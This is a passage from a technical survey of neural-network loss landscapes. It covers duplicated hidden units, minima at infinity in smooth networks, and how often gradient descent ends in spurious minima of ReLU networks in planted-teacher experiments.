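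Copying hidden units adds rows to the Jacobian J but does not increase its rank, because units with the same weight vector have proportional rows. At a spurious minimum of a five-unit network with ten inputs and biases, copying the units a thousand times leaves the rank at 60 or below. On 100 samples, the wide network therefore still fails the full-rank condition at that point, although it has far more parameters than samples. Amari, Park and Ozeki, in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, describe the same degeneracy through the Fisher information matrix, which becomes singular where hidden units coincide. With Gaussian label noise, that matrix is proportional to JJᵀ.

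Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, under gradient flow, two units with identical hidden and output weights stay identical because they receive identical gradients. Units that start out different never become identical in finite time, but they can approach each other in the limit, as they do in runs that end with duplicated units.

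### The matrix test

Suppose that the original point is a local minimum of the small network with positive loss. Whether a point on the line is still a minimum depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Shift the hidden weights of the first copy by γδ and those of the second by −(1 − γ)δ, where δ is a small vector. The first-order effects on the predictions cancel. The second-order effects do not, and they change the loss by

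½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ, with B = (v_k/n) Σ_i r_i φ″(w_k·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

Any other small movement of the copies combines such a separation with a movement that the original unit could have made, and no small movement of the original unit could lower the loss. Whether a small movement of the copies can lower the loss therefore depends on the sign of γ(1 − γ)δᵀBδ. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when 0 < γ < 1 and negative when γ < 0 or γ > 1.

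| Matrix B | 0 < γ < 1 | γ < 0 or γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | Local minima | Saddles |
| Negative definite | Saddles | Local minima |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | Saddles | Saddles |

In their 2026 paper on stationary plateaus, Ding and colleagues call B the unit's inner Hessian. It is the residual part of the Hessian from the jamming argument, restricted to the unit's hidden weights. In the small network, the Jacobian part can outweigh the negative eigenvalues of B. Copying the unit exposes them, because the copies can move in opposite directions without changing the predictions to first order.

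Ding and colleagues extend the test to any number of copies. If B is positive definite, the point is a local minimum exactly when every copy has a positive share of the output weight. If B is negative definite, it is a local minimum exactly when one share is positive and all others are negative. A division that fits neither pattern gives a saddle, provided B is not zero. With two copies, the only such divisions are the end points γ = 0 and γ = 1. With three or more, they fill a region of positive volume within the plateau, which includes the shares 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Copying a unit at a saddle always gives saddles.

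The end points matter most for escape, as in the three-point softplus example. At γ = 0 the new copy has an output weight of zero, so its hidden weights can move freely to a vector u where Σ_i r_i φ(u·x_i) is not zero, and a small output weight of the right sign then lowers the loss. For softplus or sigmoid units with biases and distinct inputs, such vectors exist arbitrarily close to w_k, because the full-rank argument rules out a residual orthogonal to the outputs of all nearby units. With one extra unit, a path of constant loss therefore connects every spurious minimum of the smaller network to a point from which the loss can decrease. Gradient descent may not find such a point, because the segment between the two end points attracts nearby starting points when B is positive definite.

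### Counting the subspaces

With many spare units, the lines become higher-dimensional flat sets, and their number grows quickly because there are many ways to divide the units into groups of copies. Şimşek and colleagues counted these sets for a student with k ≥ k* units fitted to a planted network of k* units that no narrower network can reproduce.

A critical point with r distinct units, where r < k*, produces one flat set for every way of assigning the k student units to the r weight vectors, with each vector used at least once. The number of assignments is

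G(r, k) = Σ_i (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^k, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the binomial coefficient. The sets of global minima are more varied, because a student that already contains all k* planted units may have units left over. Leftover units can take any hidden weights as long as their contributions cancel: a unit can have an output weight of zero, or a group of units can share a weight vector and have output weights that add up to zero. The number of sets is

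T(k*, k) = Σ_u C(k, u) G(k*, k − u) B_u, with u running from 0 to k − k*,

where u is the number of leftover units and B_u is the number of ways to divide them into groups (1, 1, 2, 5, 15, …). Without spare units, T is k*!, the number of orderings of the planted units. With at least one spare unit, the sets of global minima also join into a single connected set.

The following figures apply these formulas to a planted network with ten units. They assume, as Şimşek and colleagues do in their plots, that the network at each narrower width has exactly one critical point, up to reordering of its hidden units.

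| Student width k | Critical subspaces from narrower networks | Global-minimum subspaces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.6 million | 3.6 million | 27 |
| 11 | 1.4 billion | 0.24 billion | 5.8 |
| 12 | 18.8 billion | 9.1 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 244 billion | 259 billion | 0.94 |

With little extra width, the non-global subspaces outnumber the global ones, and more so for larger planted networks. For one spare unit and large k*, the subspaces that come from minima with one unit too few already outnumber the global ones by a factor of about k*/4. For very wide students, the ratio of non-global to global subspaces falls towards zero at least geometrically as width grows.

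According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the ratio drops below one at about 1.5 times the planted width. The exact factor depends on the size of the planted network. With four planted units, the ratio drops below one at five hidden units, and with ten it does so at 13, or 1.3 times the planted width. In the limit of large planted networks, the two formulas give a factor of 1.47.

### Why a count is not a probability

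With four planted units, the ratio of critical to global subspaces predicts little about whether training finds a global minimum. At width five there are 181 critical subspaces and 360 global ones. Yet when Şimşek and colleagues trained students of this width on a planted network of four sigmoid units with two inputs, using 1,681 grid points as samples and 50 random starts, only a fraction of the students found a global minimum. At width 45, all of them did.

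A count of subspaces does not measure how likely training is to end in one, because that probability depends on the volume of the subspace's basin of attraction. A strict saddle has a basin of zero volume however many copies of it exist, and Şimşek and colleagues prove that strict saddles of the narrow network become only strict saddles in the wide one. They leave open whether subspaces that come from its minima also contain only strict saddles, and the matrix test implies that they sometimes do not. Saddles can still slow a run down, so a large number of them may matter for a fixed training budget, but the count does not measure how close a typical run comes to them.

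The assumption of one critical point per width is also arbitrary. Martinelli and colleagues note that the number of distinct minima can grow exponentially with width, which would multiply the first column of counts and move the crossing. The ratio is the same for every planted network of a given size, but two such networks can have very different success rates.

A further objection is that T counts only the global minima that reproduce the planted function through copies and cancelling units. Şimşek and colleagues prove that these are the only global minima if the data cover the whole input space and the activation meets a condition on its derivatives. Neither softplus nor the sigmoid meets the condition, but the sum of a softplus and a rescaled sigmoid does. With this sum as the activation, all 50 students of width ten learned a planted network of width four, and each of their 500 hidden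 units was either a copy of a planted unit or part of a cancelling group. When parameters outnumber samples, however, most exact fits do not reproduce the planted function, so T omits them.

### How often training ends on duplicated units

Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training stops on one of Fukumizu and Amari's lines. They trained networks with one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs, the logarithm of a modified Rosenbrock function, which has a curved and asymmetric valley. The activation was again the sum of a sigmoid and a softplus. They used 10,000 samples on a grid and doubled the number of random starts with each added unit, from 100 for one unit to 1,600 for five. They followed the gradient flow with a numerical solver until the runs converged.

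Without biases, 10 to 30 per cent of runs in networks with more than one unit ended with duplicated units. Such runs are easy to recognise because networks of different widths end at exactly the same loss. With biases, duplicated units almost disappeared.

The size of the matrix B offers a partial explanation. All eigenvalues of B must have the same sign, and a bias adds a row and a column. In a symmetric matrix with Gaussian random entries (in the standard rotation-invariant form), all eigenvalues share a sign with probability 29 per cent for two rows and 5 per cent for three. The B of a trained network is not such a random matrix, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that duplicated minima should be rarer with ten inputs than with two. Petzka and Sminchisescu had similarly argued that these minima are unlikely in networks with several outputs or several hidden layers, where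 a second matrix must also vanish.

These networks had at most about twenty parameters for 10,000 samples, so the experiment measures how copied units behave as width grows but does not directly test networks with more parameters than samples.

### Channels to infinity

Training with biases rarely stops on the lines, but it often ends up moving parallel to them. Martinelli and colleagues found this when they started gradient flow near a line of saddles. Some runs went to an ordinary minimum. Others entered a channel in which the output weights of two units grew without bound, with opposite signs, while their hidden weights became equal. In the channel, the loss kept falling, but extremely slowly.

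To see what such a pair computes, let w be the average of the two hidden weight vectors, 2ε the distance between them, and Δ the unit vector that points from one to the other. The hidden weights are then w + εΔ and w − εΔ. Write the output weights as c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε), where c is their sum. As ε shrinks with a and c held fixed, the large parts of the output weights multiply the difference between two nearly equal outputs, and this product tends to a derivative. The pair's contribution tends to

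c φ(w·x) + a (Δ·x) φ′(w·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit: a linear function of the input, a(Δ·x), multiplied by a gate φ′(w·x) between 0 and 1. For softplus, the gate is a sigmoid. No two softplus units with finite weights compute this function exactly, so a pair can reach it only in the limit as its weights diverge. With groups of three or more units, the limit can also contain second and higher derivatives.

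Madden and Thrampoulidis's proof of memory capacity also relies on pairs of nearly identical hidden units with output weights of order 1/ε. In the channels, gradient flow produces such pairs by itself, at least one or a few at a time.

The error of the approximation is of order ε², because the first-order terms cancel. The loss in a channel is therefore close to L∞ + hε², where L∞ is its limit and h is a constant. If h is positive, the loss keeps falling as ε shrinks. Let D = a/ε be the difference between the two output weights. The excess loss is then C/D² with C = ha², its slope falls as 1/D³, and gradient flow on the two output weights gives

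dD/dt = 4C/D³, so D grows in proportion to t^(1/4).

Output weights twice as large take sixteen times as long to reach, and an excess loss ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long. This agrees with Martinelli and colleagues' observation that their solvers never stopped in a channel, but that 1/ε never rose above a few hundred with reasonable computing budgets.

They therefore added a shortcut that repeatedly halves ε and then lets the flow settle again. In a network with eight inputs, eight softplus units and 81 parameters, the loss kept decreasing while c, a and the direction Δ approached constants. This is good evidence that the minimum lies at infinity, but there is still no proof for general networks.

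### How often training enters a channel

In their main experiment, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from ordinary random starts, with no line of saddles nearby. All the networks had biases, and each setting had 50 starts. The networks with one hidden layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hidden units, and either softplus or erf (the error function, a smooth step) as activation. A few networks had two or three hidden layers. The targets were the modified Rosenbrock function and random functions with four degrees of roughness.

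A run counted as a channel only if it met three conditions:

- the norm of all its weights exceeded 1,000;
- the cosine distance between the hidden weights of two units was below 0.001;
- more than 90 per cent of each late weight update lay within the subspace that belongs to the pair.

Martinelli and colleagues found channels on every type of target and describe the probability of reaching one as substantial. They plot a separate estimate for each combination of target and architecture but give no overall percentage. For a given architecture, channels were more frequent when the target was rougher, possibly because a gated linear unit can bend more sharply than a softplus unit.

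Runs that ended in channels reached about the same losses as runs that converged to finite minima, but in most of these experiments the network could not fit the target exactly. The largest networks had 289 parameters for 10,000 samples. No one has measured how often over-parameterised networks enter channels, and the frequencies in these experiments may not apply to them, because many exact fits with finite weights exist once p is well above n.

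The best solution can itself lie at the end of a channel. Martinelli and colleagues analysed the population loss of a network with four weights, in which two erf units without biases fit a one-input target that is the sum of two steep steps. Training can end on a segment of minima with duplicated units, in a channel with a moderate loss, or in a channel with a low loss. The global optimum is at the end of the low-loss channel, so no finite setting of the weights attains the lowest loss.

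Ordinary optimisers enter these channels but soon stop advancing. The steepest curvature of the loss grows as 1/ε² along a channel, and gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/α. The run therefore stalls at a value of ε proportional to √α, and halving that value requires dividing the step size by four. In the example, both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, got stuck early.

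### Targets that only infinite weights can fit

Minima at infinity also occur without any pair of opposite output weights. The simplest case is the target x² with one input. For softplus,

φ(εx) + φ(−εx) = 2 log 2 + ε²x²/4 − ε⁴x⁴/96 + …

Two hidden units with weights ε and −ε, output weights of 4/ε² and a constant added to the output therefore approximate x² with an error of about ε²x⁴/24. For inputs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.0004 and the output weights are 400. For ε = 0.01, the error is a hundred times smaller and the output weights are 40,000. The loss can be made arbitrarily small, but a softplus network grows at most linearly for large inputs, so it can never equal x² exactly.

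Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a general theorem. The name stands for "sublinear analytic definable", a class of activations that includes softplus, the sigmoid and tanh. For any polynomial target of degree two or more, they prove two things:

- On a large enough data set, for almost all choices of inputs, no setting of the weights gives zero loss.
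- With enough hidden units, the loss nevertheless comes arbitrarily close to zero.

For d inputs, one output and a target of degree q, a width of C(q + d, d) − d is enough. For a quadratic target, this is two units with one input and 56 units with ten inputs.

They combine this with a result that, under any gradient flow in such networks, the weights either converge to a critical point or grow without bound, while the loss tends to one of finitely many values. Consequently, once the loss falls below a certain threshold above its infimum, it tends to the infimum. For a polynomial target the infimum is zero and no finite weights reach it, so a flow whose loss gets close enough to zero must diverge. The theorem does not give the size of the threshold, and Kranz and colleagues cannot yet prove the same for gradient descent with finite steps.

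How large is "large enough" depends on the network's width. By Madden and Thrampoulidis's theorem, a softplus network can fit any labels exactly on generic inputs when k is even and kd ≥ 2n. The data set must therefore have more than kd/2 samples before the first part can apply. For 56 units and ten inputs, this means more than 280 samples, against 673 parameters. It is unclear whether the first part already applies between 280 and 673 samples, where the network is over-parameterised.

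Kranz and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomial targets with one, two and four inputs, using five activations and twenty random starts for each. The weights grew as the loss approached zero, even when the runs did not start near the optimum. The same happened in networks that learned solutions of partial differential equations or classified handwritten digits. Growing weights alone do not prove that the minimum is at infinity, since weights also grow on the way to a distant finite minimum. In classification, the cross-entropy loss is also known to drive weights to infinity for a different reason.

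The theorem does not hold for ReLU networks, where a global minimum exists for polynomial targets. It also does not hold with a penalty on the squared weights, which guarantees a global minimum at finite weights.

### Counting minima when the weights diverge

The loss of a run in a channel is still falling, so the run is at neither a local minimum nor a saddle. An experimenter who sorts finished runs into "global minimum" and "spurious minimum" will nevertheless put it in one of the two groups, and the choice depends on the stopping rule.

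A run far along a channel passes even the strict tests of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, because the gradient is of order 1/D³, the loss changes imperceptibly, and the curvature along the channel is tiny but positive. Only the size of the weights and the similarity of the hidden units distinguish it from a run at a finite minimum, and both need a cut-off, such as the norm of 1,000 that Martinelli and colleagues chose. With that cut-off, a run in a channel that stopped at a norm of 500 would have counted as a finite minimum.

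In the softplus measurements with planted labels, the planted network fits the data exactly with finite weights, so a run in a channel with positive limiting loss has failed to reach the global minimum. A theorem about finite local minima would not rule out this kind of failure. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues did not record weight norms, so some of the failures they attributed to spurious minima may have been runs in channels. The sloping labels in the three-point softplus example cause the same kind of failure on a small scale.

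The opposite error occurs when the optimum lies at infinity. No run can then reach a global minimum, and whether a run counts as successful depends on the loss threshold and the training time. If the excess loss shrinks as t^(−1/2), a threshold a hundred times stricter requires ten thousand times as much training, so tightening the threshold can reduce the measured success rate from 100 per cent to zero.

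Weight decay removes the ambiguity by changing the problem. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to a channel's loss C/D², where D is the output-weight difference, gives a finite minimum at D = (4C/λ)^(1/4). For C = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁸, D is about 140. Every channel that attracts training then ends in an ordinary local minimum, so the number of finite minima can jump as soon as λ is positive. Christof's result that spurious minima survive such a penalty is consistent with this, although his proof does not rely on channels.

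Duplicated units also make it meaningless to count individual minima, because one minimum of a narrow network becomes a continuum in a wider one. By the theorem of Kranz and colleagues, training a given smooth network on a given data set can end at only finitely many loss levels, including those approached as the weights grow without bound. An experiment can therefore report how many runs approach each level, and whether their weights are still growing, without deciding what counts as a minimum.

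## ReLU networks: how often spurious minima occur and how often training reaches them

On almost any finite data set, a ReLU network has spurious minima at every width that allows a better fit than a linear function. If each hidden unit has a bias, some choices of weights make every unit active on every sample. Small changes to these weights leave all units active, so near this point the network can compute only linear functions of the input plus a constant. If it already computes the best such function, no small change lowers the loss. Karhadkar and colleagues credit general versions of this construction to papers from 2019 and 2020.

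ReLU networks have spurious minima whenever no linear function fits the labels exactly, whereas the known spurious minima of very wide softplus networks need specially chosen labels. Adding parameters therefore cannot remove spurious minima from a ReLU network, though it may make them so rare that training almost never stops at one.

### Activation regions

For a single hidden unit, the plane w·x_i = 0 divides the space of weight vectors into a side where the unit is active on sample x_i and a side where it is inactive. An activation region is a set of hidden weights for which the on/off pattern of all k units on all n samples stays the same. The pattern is a k-by-n matrix A of zeros and ones. Inside a region the predictions are linear in the hidden weights, and column i of the hidden part of the Jacobian consists of k blocks, the j-th being v_j A_ji x_i.

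The rank of this matrix does not depend on the output weights as long as none of them is zero, and for generic inputs it depends only on A. If the rank is n, every critical point inside the region has zero loss. This argument does not cover the boundaries between regions, where the loss has kinks.

The simplest way for a region to fail is for some sample to activate no unit. That sample's column in the Jacobian is then zero, and its prediction stays at zero whatever its label. In a network without biases, each unit is active on a given sample with probability one half at random initialisation, so the sample activates none of the k units with probability 2^(−k). With 100 samples, the expected number that activate no unit is about 0.1 for ten units and 0.0001 for twenty.

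### Counting the regions

Karhadkar and colleagues proved that, for generic data, every differentiable critical point with non-zero output weights is a global minimum in all but a fraction ε of the 2^(nk) activation patterns. This holds if kd is at least n and k is at least a constant times log(n/(εd)).

A special choice of inputs makes the result plausible. Suppose the first n/d samples all equal the first coordinate vector, the next n/d the second, and so on. The Jacobian then splits into d blocks, each with n/d columns of A, and it has rank n if the columns within each block are linearly independent. This requires k ≥ n/d. Large random matrices of zeros and ones are very rarely singular, so most patterns give rank n. If a pattern gives rank n for one set of inputs, it does so for generic inputs, because the Jacobian's minors are polynomials in the inputs.

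The weakness of this count is that most patterns do not occur. For inputs in general position, the number of non-empty regions is

(2 Σ_l C(n−1, l))^k, with l running from 0 to d − 1.

For 100 samples in ten dimensions, one unit can produce about 3.8 × 10¹² of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ activation patterns. With ten units, the patterns that occur make up about one part in 10¹⁷⁵ of the total, so all of them could belong to the exceptional fraction ε. Adding units does not rule this out, because the share of patterns that occur shrinks by more than 17 orders of magnitude per unit, while ε in this argument cannot fall below 2^(−k) for k units, the share of patterns that leave a given sample without an active unit.

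The count applies directly to the non-empty regions only when d ≥ n, because then every pattern occurs. But a linear function can then already fit any labels on generic inputs. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also bound the share of bad regions by volume, under extra assumptions on the data. In their experiments, most regions had a full-rank Jacobian when the network was sufficiently over-parameterised, but many did not when it wasn't.

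The one-input case with biases is easier to analyse because the non-empty regions can be listed. If k is at least a constant times n log(n/ε), all but a fraction ε of these regions contain no spurious minimum, even on their boundaries. If there are at least that many units with positive output weights and that many with negative ones, most regions also contain global minima.

With one input, each unit switches on or off at a single breakpoint. If three neighbouring samples have no breakpoint between them, small weight changes shift their predictions by amounts that lie on a straight line when plotted against the input, so the Jacobian cannot have rank n. The factor log n comes from the need to avoid every such triple. In a non-empty region picked at random, a network with 100 units and 100 samples has about 13 of them, although it has 300 parameters. Reducing the expected number to 0.01 takes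 about 460 units. A rank-deficient region need not contain a spurious minimum, but for one-dimensional data a parameter count somewhat above n is far from enough for this guarantee.

### Regions weighted by volume

A region matters for training only if the weights are likely to be in it. Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially Vanishing Sub-Optimal Local Minima in Multilayer Neural Networks*, therefore measured each region by its angular volume, the probability that Gaussian hidden weights fall inside it. They studied squared loss with labels of zero or one, for ReLU and leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small rather than zero. They counted a minimum as bad if the network misclassifies more than a fixed fraction ε of the samples.

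Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a number of samples that tends to infinity, an input dimension between √n and n, and a width between (n log⁴n)/d and n. For ReLU, the regions that contain a bad differentiable minimum then have an expected total volume of at most about

exp(−γ n^(3/4) (kd)^(1/4)), with γ = 0.23 ε^(3/4).

With high probability, this total is also exponentially small compared with the volume of the regions that contain a perfect classifier. The proof uses the equation Jr = 0, which forces the pattern matrix A to have low rank if many residuals are nonzero. Random weights on random inputs almost never produce such a pattern.

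The over-parameterisation that the theorem requires is mild only in the limit. The factor log⁴n is about 450 for 100 samples and about 36,000 for a million, so the theorem does not cover the small experiments with planted softplus networks. In practice, smaller networks can be enough. On two-class versions of the image data sets CIFAR and ImageNet, Soudry and Hoffer reached training errors below 0.1 per cent with only 16 and 105 hidden units respectively, about n/d in both cases. Few of their runs appeared to converge to kinks.

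### Minima that lie outside their own region

Inside a region, the squared loss is a convex function of the products v_j w_j, so a formula gives the location of its minimum. That location may lie outside the region, where the formula no longer applies. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2* (Liu, 2020) estimated how often the minimum lies inside.

He simplified the network to get an explicit probability. The data are one-dimensional, with two Gaussian classes centred at 1 and −1. The output weights are fixed at ±1, and only the breakpoints move. A region contains its own minimum if no sample lies between the current breakpoints and their optimal positions. If each of n samples falls into one of these gaps with probability P, the region contains its own minimum with probability (1 − P)^n, which is about 0.6 per cent for 100 samples and P = 0.05.

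Liu found a high probability near the global minimum, where the gaps are small, and far from the data, where a unit is inactive on all samples and moving it does not change the loss. He also designed a linear-programming test for higher dimensions and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. He found no bad differentiable minima at typical weights once some hidden units were active, and gradient descent always left the regions where it started.

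His calculation does not require kd > n, so it is not evidence about over-parameterisation. It also applies to good minima as well as bad ones, since few regions contain any minimum. Gradient descent passes through many regions before it stops, and it can end at a spurious minimum even if only one region in a billion contains one. Soudry and Hoffer's comparison with the volume of good regions comes closer to the success rate, but it measures where random weights fall, not where training takes them. They describe such results as a necessary first step, not a guarantee of convergence.

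### An orthonormal planted network

Direct measurements of where training ends come from a problem with unlimited data, in which only extra width can help. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir set it up in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the planted network adds up k* ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The student adds up k units of the same kind. Neither network has biases, and all output weights stay at one. For two weight vectors at an angle θ,

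E[φ(w·x) φ(u·x)] = (1/2π) |w| |u| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

so the population loss has an exact formula and gradient descent can run on it without any samples.

Their existence proof starts from a point where gradient descent has stopped. The gradient there is tiny but not exactly zero, so the point itself need not be a minimum. Let L be the loss at that point, g the norm of the gradient, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance t in any direction, the loss is at least

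L + t (λt/2 − Bt²/6 − g).

If g < 3λ²/(8B), the bracket is positive for some t. The loss everywhere on the sphere of radius t is then higher than at its centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. A separate bound shows that the loss there is above zero. Safran and Shamir checked all these inequalities by computer in exact arithmetic. For six units they found λ ≥ 0.0047 and a minimum within about 10⁻⁷ of the stopping point, with a loss of at least 0.025.

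The proof covers students with the same width k* as the planted network, for k* from 6 to 20, and students with one extra unit, for k* = 8 and k* from 10 to 19. The minima persist when the input dimension exceeds k*. They also persist for most randomly drawn planted networks in high dimensions, because random weight vectors there are almost perpendicular.

### How often gradient descent ends in these minima

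Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts per size and verified almost every suspicious end point. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp Description of Local Minima in the Loss Landscape*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts per size. They followed the gradient flow through equations for the inner products between weight vectors, which determine the loss. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a spurious minimum.

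| Planted units k* | k = k*, Safran and Shamir | k = k*, Huang and colleagues | k = k* + 1, Safran and Shamir | k = k* + 1, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 18% | 28.6% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

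Safran and Shamir's runs always seemed to reach the global minimum when there were fewer than six planted units. With six, three runs in a thousand failed, and with 20, 94 per cent failed. When the trained network had two or more extra units, they found no spurious minimum for any number of planted units up to 20.

The two studies agree well at equal width but not with one extra unit. For 17 planted units the gap is 16 percentage points, much larger than the smaller experiment's standard error of about 1.3 points. The studies used different starting distributions and stopping rules, and between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent of Huang and colleagues' runs with one extra unit had not converged. In both studies, one extra unit helps much less when the planted network is large.

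The trend is the reverse of the one in the experiments with 100 samples. There, planted softplus networks of 13 or more units gave no failures, while here 73 per cent of runs failed for 13 units. The softplus students gained parameters relative to a fixed number of samples, until many functions fitted the data. The ReLU students face unlimited data, so a larger student of the planted width only has a harder function to reproduce. (The activation, the training of the output weights and the planted vectors differ too.)

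Networks at these minima still approximate the target well. The planted output has a variance of about 0.34k*, and the mean squared error at a spurious minimum is twice the reported loss. That error is about 2.4 per cent of the variance for six units and about 1 per cent for 20. An experimenter who counted an error of 3 per cent of the variance as a fit would have seen no failures.

### Units that point the wrong way

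Huang and colleagues found that the final losses cluster at a few levels. Each level corresponds to a particular number of anti-aligned units, which are student units that point away from the planted vectors they should match. They assumed that all anti-aligned units share one role and all the other units share another. For a student with as many units as there are planted vectors, this reduced the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations that do not depend on the input dimension. The losses computed from these equations closely match the observed levels.

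A reversed unit can be stable because ReLU satisfies φ(−z) = φ(z) − z. If a unit has the weight vector −u instead of u, its error is the linear function −u·x, and the other units can supply most of the missing u·x by each tilting slightly towards u. In Safran and Shamir's minimum with six units, the reversed unit has a component of −0.60 along its planted vector, and the other five have 0.31 each. The six components sum to 0.94, close to the planted value of 1. Each unit has to tilt less in a larger network, which may be why these minima appear only in networks with six or more units and trap more runs as the networks grow.

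The price of the tilting is a worse fit elsewhere. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, use the fact that ReLU is the sum of |z|/2 and z/2 to split the population loss into two parts. One is the loss of the same student and planted networks with |z|/2 as the activation. The other is

(1/8) |Σ_j w_j − Σ_m w*_m|²,

where w*_m are the planted vectors and all output weights are one. In the six-unit example, the second part comes to only about 0.0005 of the total of 0.025. The units have almost repaired the linear error, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from their tilt.

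### What one or two spare units change

For 17 planted units, Huang and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 starts ended with each number of anti-aligned units.

| Student units k | Global minimum | 1 anti-aligned | 2 anti-aligned | 3 anti-aligned | 4 anti-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 27.52% | 29.05% | 18.94% | 7.55% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 0% | 2.10% | 10.83% | 8.99% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0% |

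One spare unit eliminates the family with a single anti-aligned unit but not the more complicated ones, and runs with four anti-aligned units became slightly more frequent. Almost a fifth of the runs are unaccounted for in the row for 18 units. Some had not converged, and others probably had five or six anti-aligned units, since Huang and colleagues show examples of both. With two spare units, 36 of 10,000 runs still ended in a spurious minimum, so such minima evidently exist at a size where Safran and Shamir found none in 1,000 runs.

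A spare unit helps because it can start to do the missing work. Suppose a student with some of its weight vectors at zero is at a point with positive loss, where the gradient is zero for all its other units. Let r(x) be the student's output minus the planted output. ReLU satisfies φ(z) = zφ′(z), so the gradient condition gives E[r φ(w_j·x)] = 0 for every unit. It follows that

2L = E[r²] = −Σ_m E[r φ(w*_m·x)].

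Since L is positive, at least one term E[r φ(w*_m·x)] is negative. If a zero-weight unit grows slightly in the direction w*_m for that m, the loss falls in proportion to the length of its weight vector. Adding a zero-weight unit therefore turns every spurious minimum of this problem into a point from which the loss can decrease.

Huang and colleagues also cite a 2021 theorem by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir about neuron splitting, the copying of a hidden unit. When a student network is as wide as its teacher and its weight norms meet a certain condition, splitting a unit at a spurious minimum creates a direction of negative curvature, so the minimum becomes a saddle. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations. After a small random disturbance, a student as wide as its teacher returned to its spurious minimum, while a student with a spare unit escaped.

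The spurious minima that still occur with k* + 1 units are therefore new configurations that involve the extra unit. The smallest one that Safran and Shamir verified has eight planted and nine student units. Seven student units lie close to planted vectors, and the other two point away from the eighth, with components of −0.19 and −0.49 along it. These two units are not copies of each other, and removing either would not leave a minimum of the smaller network.

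Researchers disagree about whether these surviving minima are isolated. Huang and colleagues searched for paths of lowest loss between two versions of the same minimum that differ only in the order of the units. With one spare unit they found paths of constant loss, and concluded that the minima merge into connected flat sets. Safran and Shamir's exact calculations gave a strictly positive smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at almost every minimum they found with one spare unit, about 0.007 for 17 planted units. The loss must rise in every direction from such a point, so no path of constant loss can leave it. The eigenvalues are the stronger evidence, because the numerical paths may cross barriers too low to detect or connect a different kind of minimum.

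Huang and colleagues' tables give inconsistent success rates for plain gradient descent. The rates are 64.18 per cent with 18 units and 77.50 per cent with 19 in their comparison of optimisers, but 59.29 and 99.63 per cent in the table by families. An appendix table gives 57.50 per cent for 18 units. With 10,000 starts the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so chance does not explain these gaps, and Huang and colleagues do not explain them.

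For 19 units, the higher figure is much more credible. In the same comparison, 99.48 per cent of runs succeeded when training also adjusted the output weights. Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs without a spurious minimum would be practically impossible if 22 per cent of starts ended in one. The lower figure, 77.50 per cent, may include unfinished runs, but this is a guess. For 18 units, the evidence supports only a range of about 57 to 64 per cent.

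The choice of optimiser makes little difference if the lengths of the weight vectors can change. Training the output weights as well gave 13.24 per cent for 17 units and 67.91 per cent for 18. Forcing all weight vectors to keep the same length slows training. With spare units, it also makes zero loss unattainable, because those units can no longer shrink to zero.

### A spurious minimum at every width

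In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that extra width does not always remove these minima. Their planted network has two inputs and three units of weight one, whose weight vectors point at 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student width from three upwards, the population loss has a spurious minimum at which all output weights are positive. The proof is certified in the proof checker Lean.

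They first used a computer-assisted argument like Safran and Shamir's to locate a minimum of the three-unit student that is strict apart from the usual rescaling of hidden against output weights. The curvature at one of the three units allows any number of copies to replace it, splitting its output weight into positive parts, and still leave a local minimum. Training a student with 1,000 units can therefore stop at a function that three units can compute. The minimum is flat at all widths above three, and, as with other duplicated units, a path of constant loss leads from it to a point where the loss can fall.

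Non-orthogonal planted vectors thus produce spurious minima with far fewer units than the six that Safran and Shamir needed. Another theorem covers problems with two inputs and k* planted units. At any critical point where all the student's output weights are positive, its units have at most 2k* distinct directions. With three planted units, a student of any width has at most six directions at such a point.

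The theorem about persistence does not estimate how many starts lead to the minimum, and Zimmermann and colleagues stress that they study the landscape, not any training algorithm. Spurious minima can exist but rarely be reached. With 17 orthogonal planted units, they remained when the network had two spare units, but fewer than one start in 250 ended in one.

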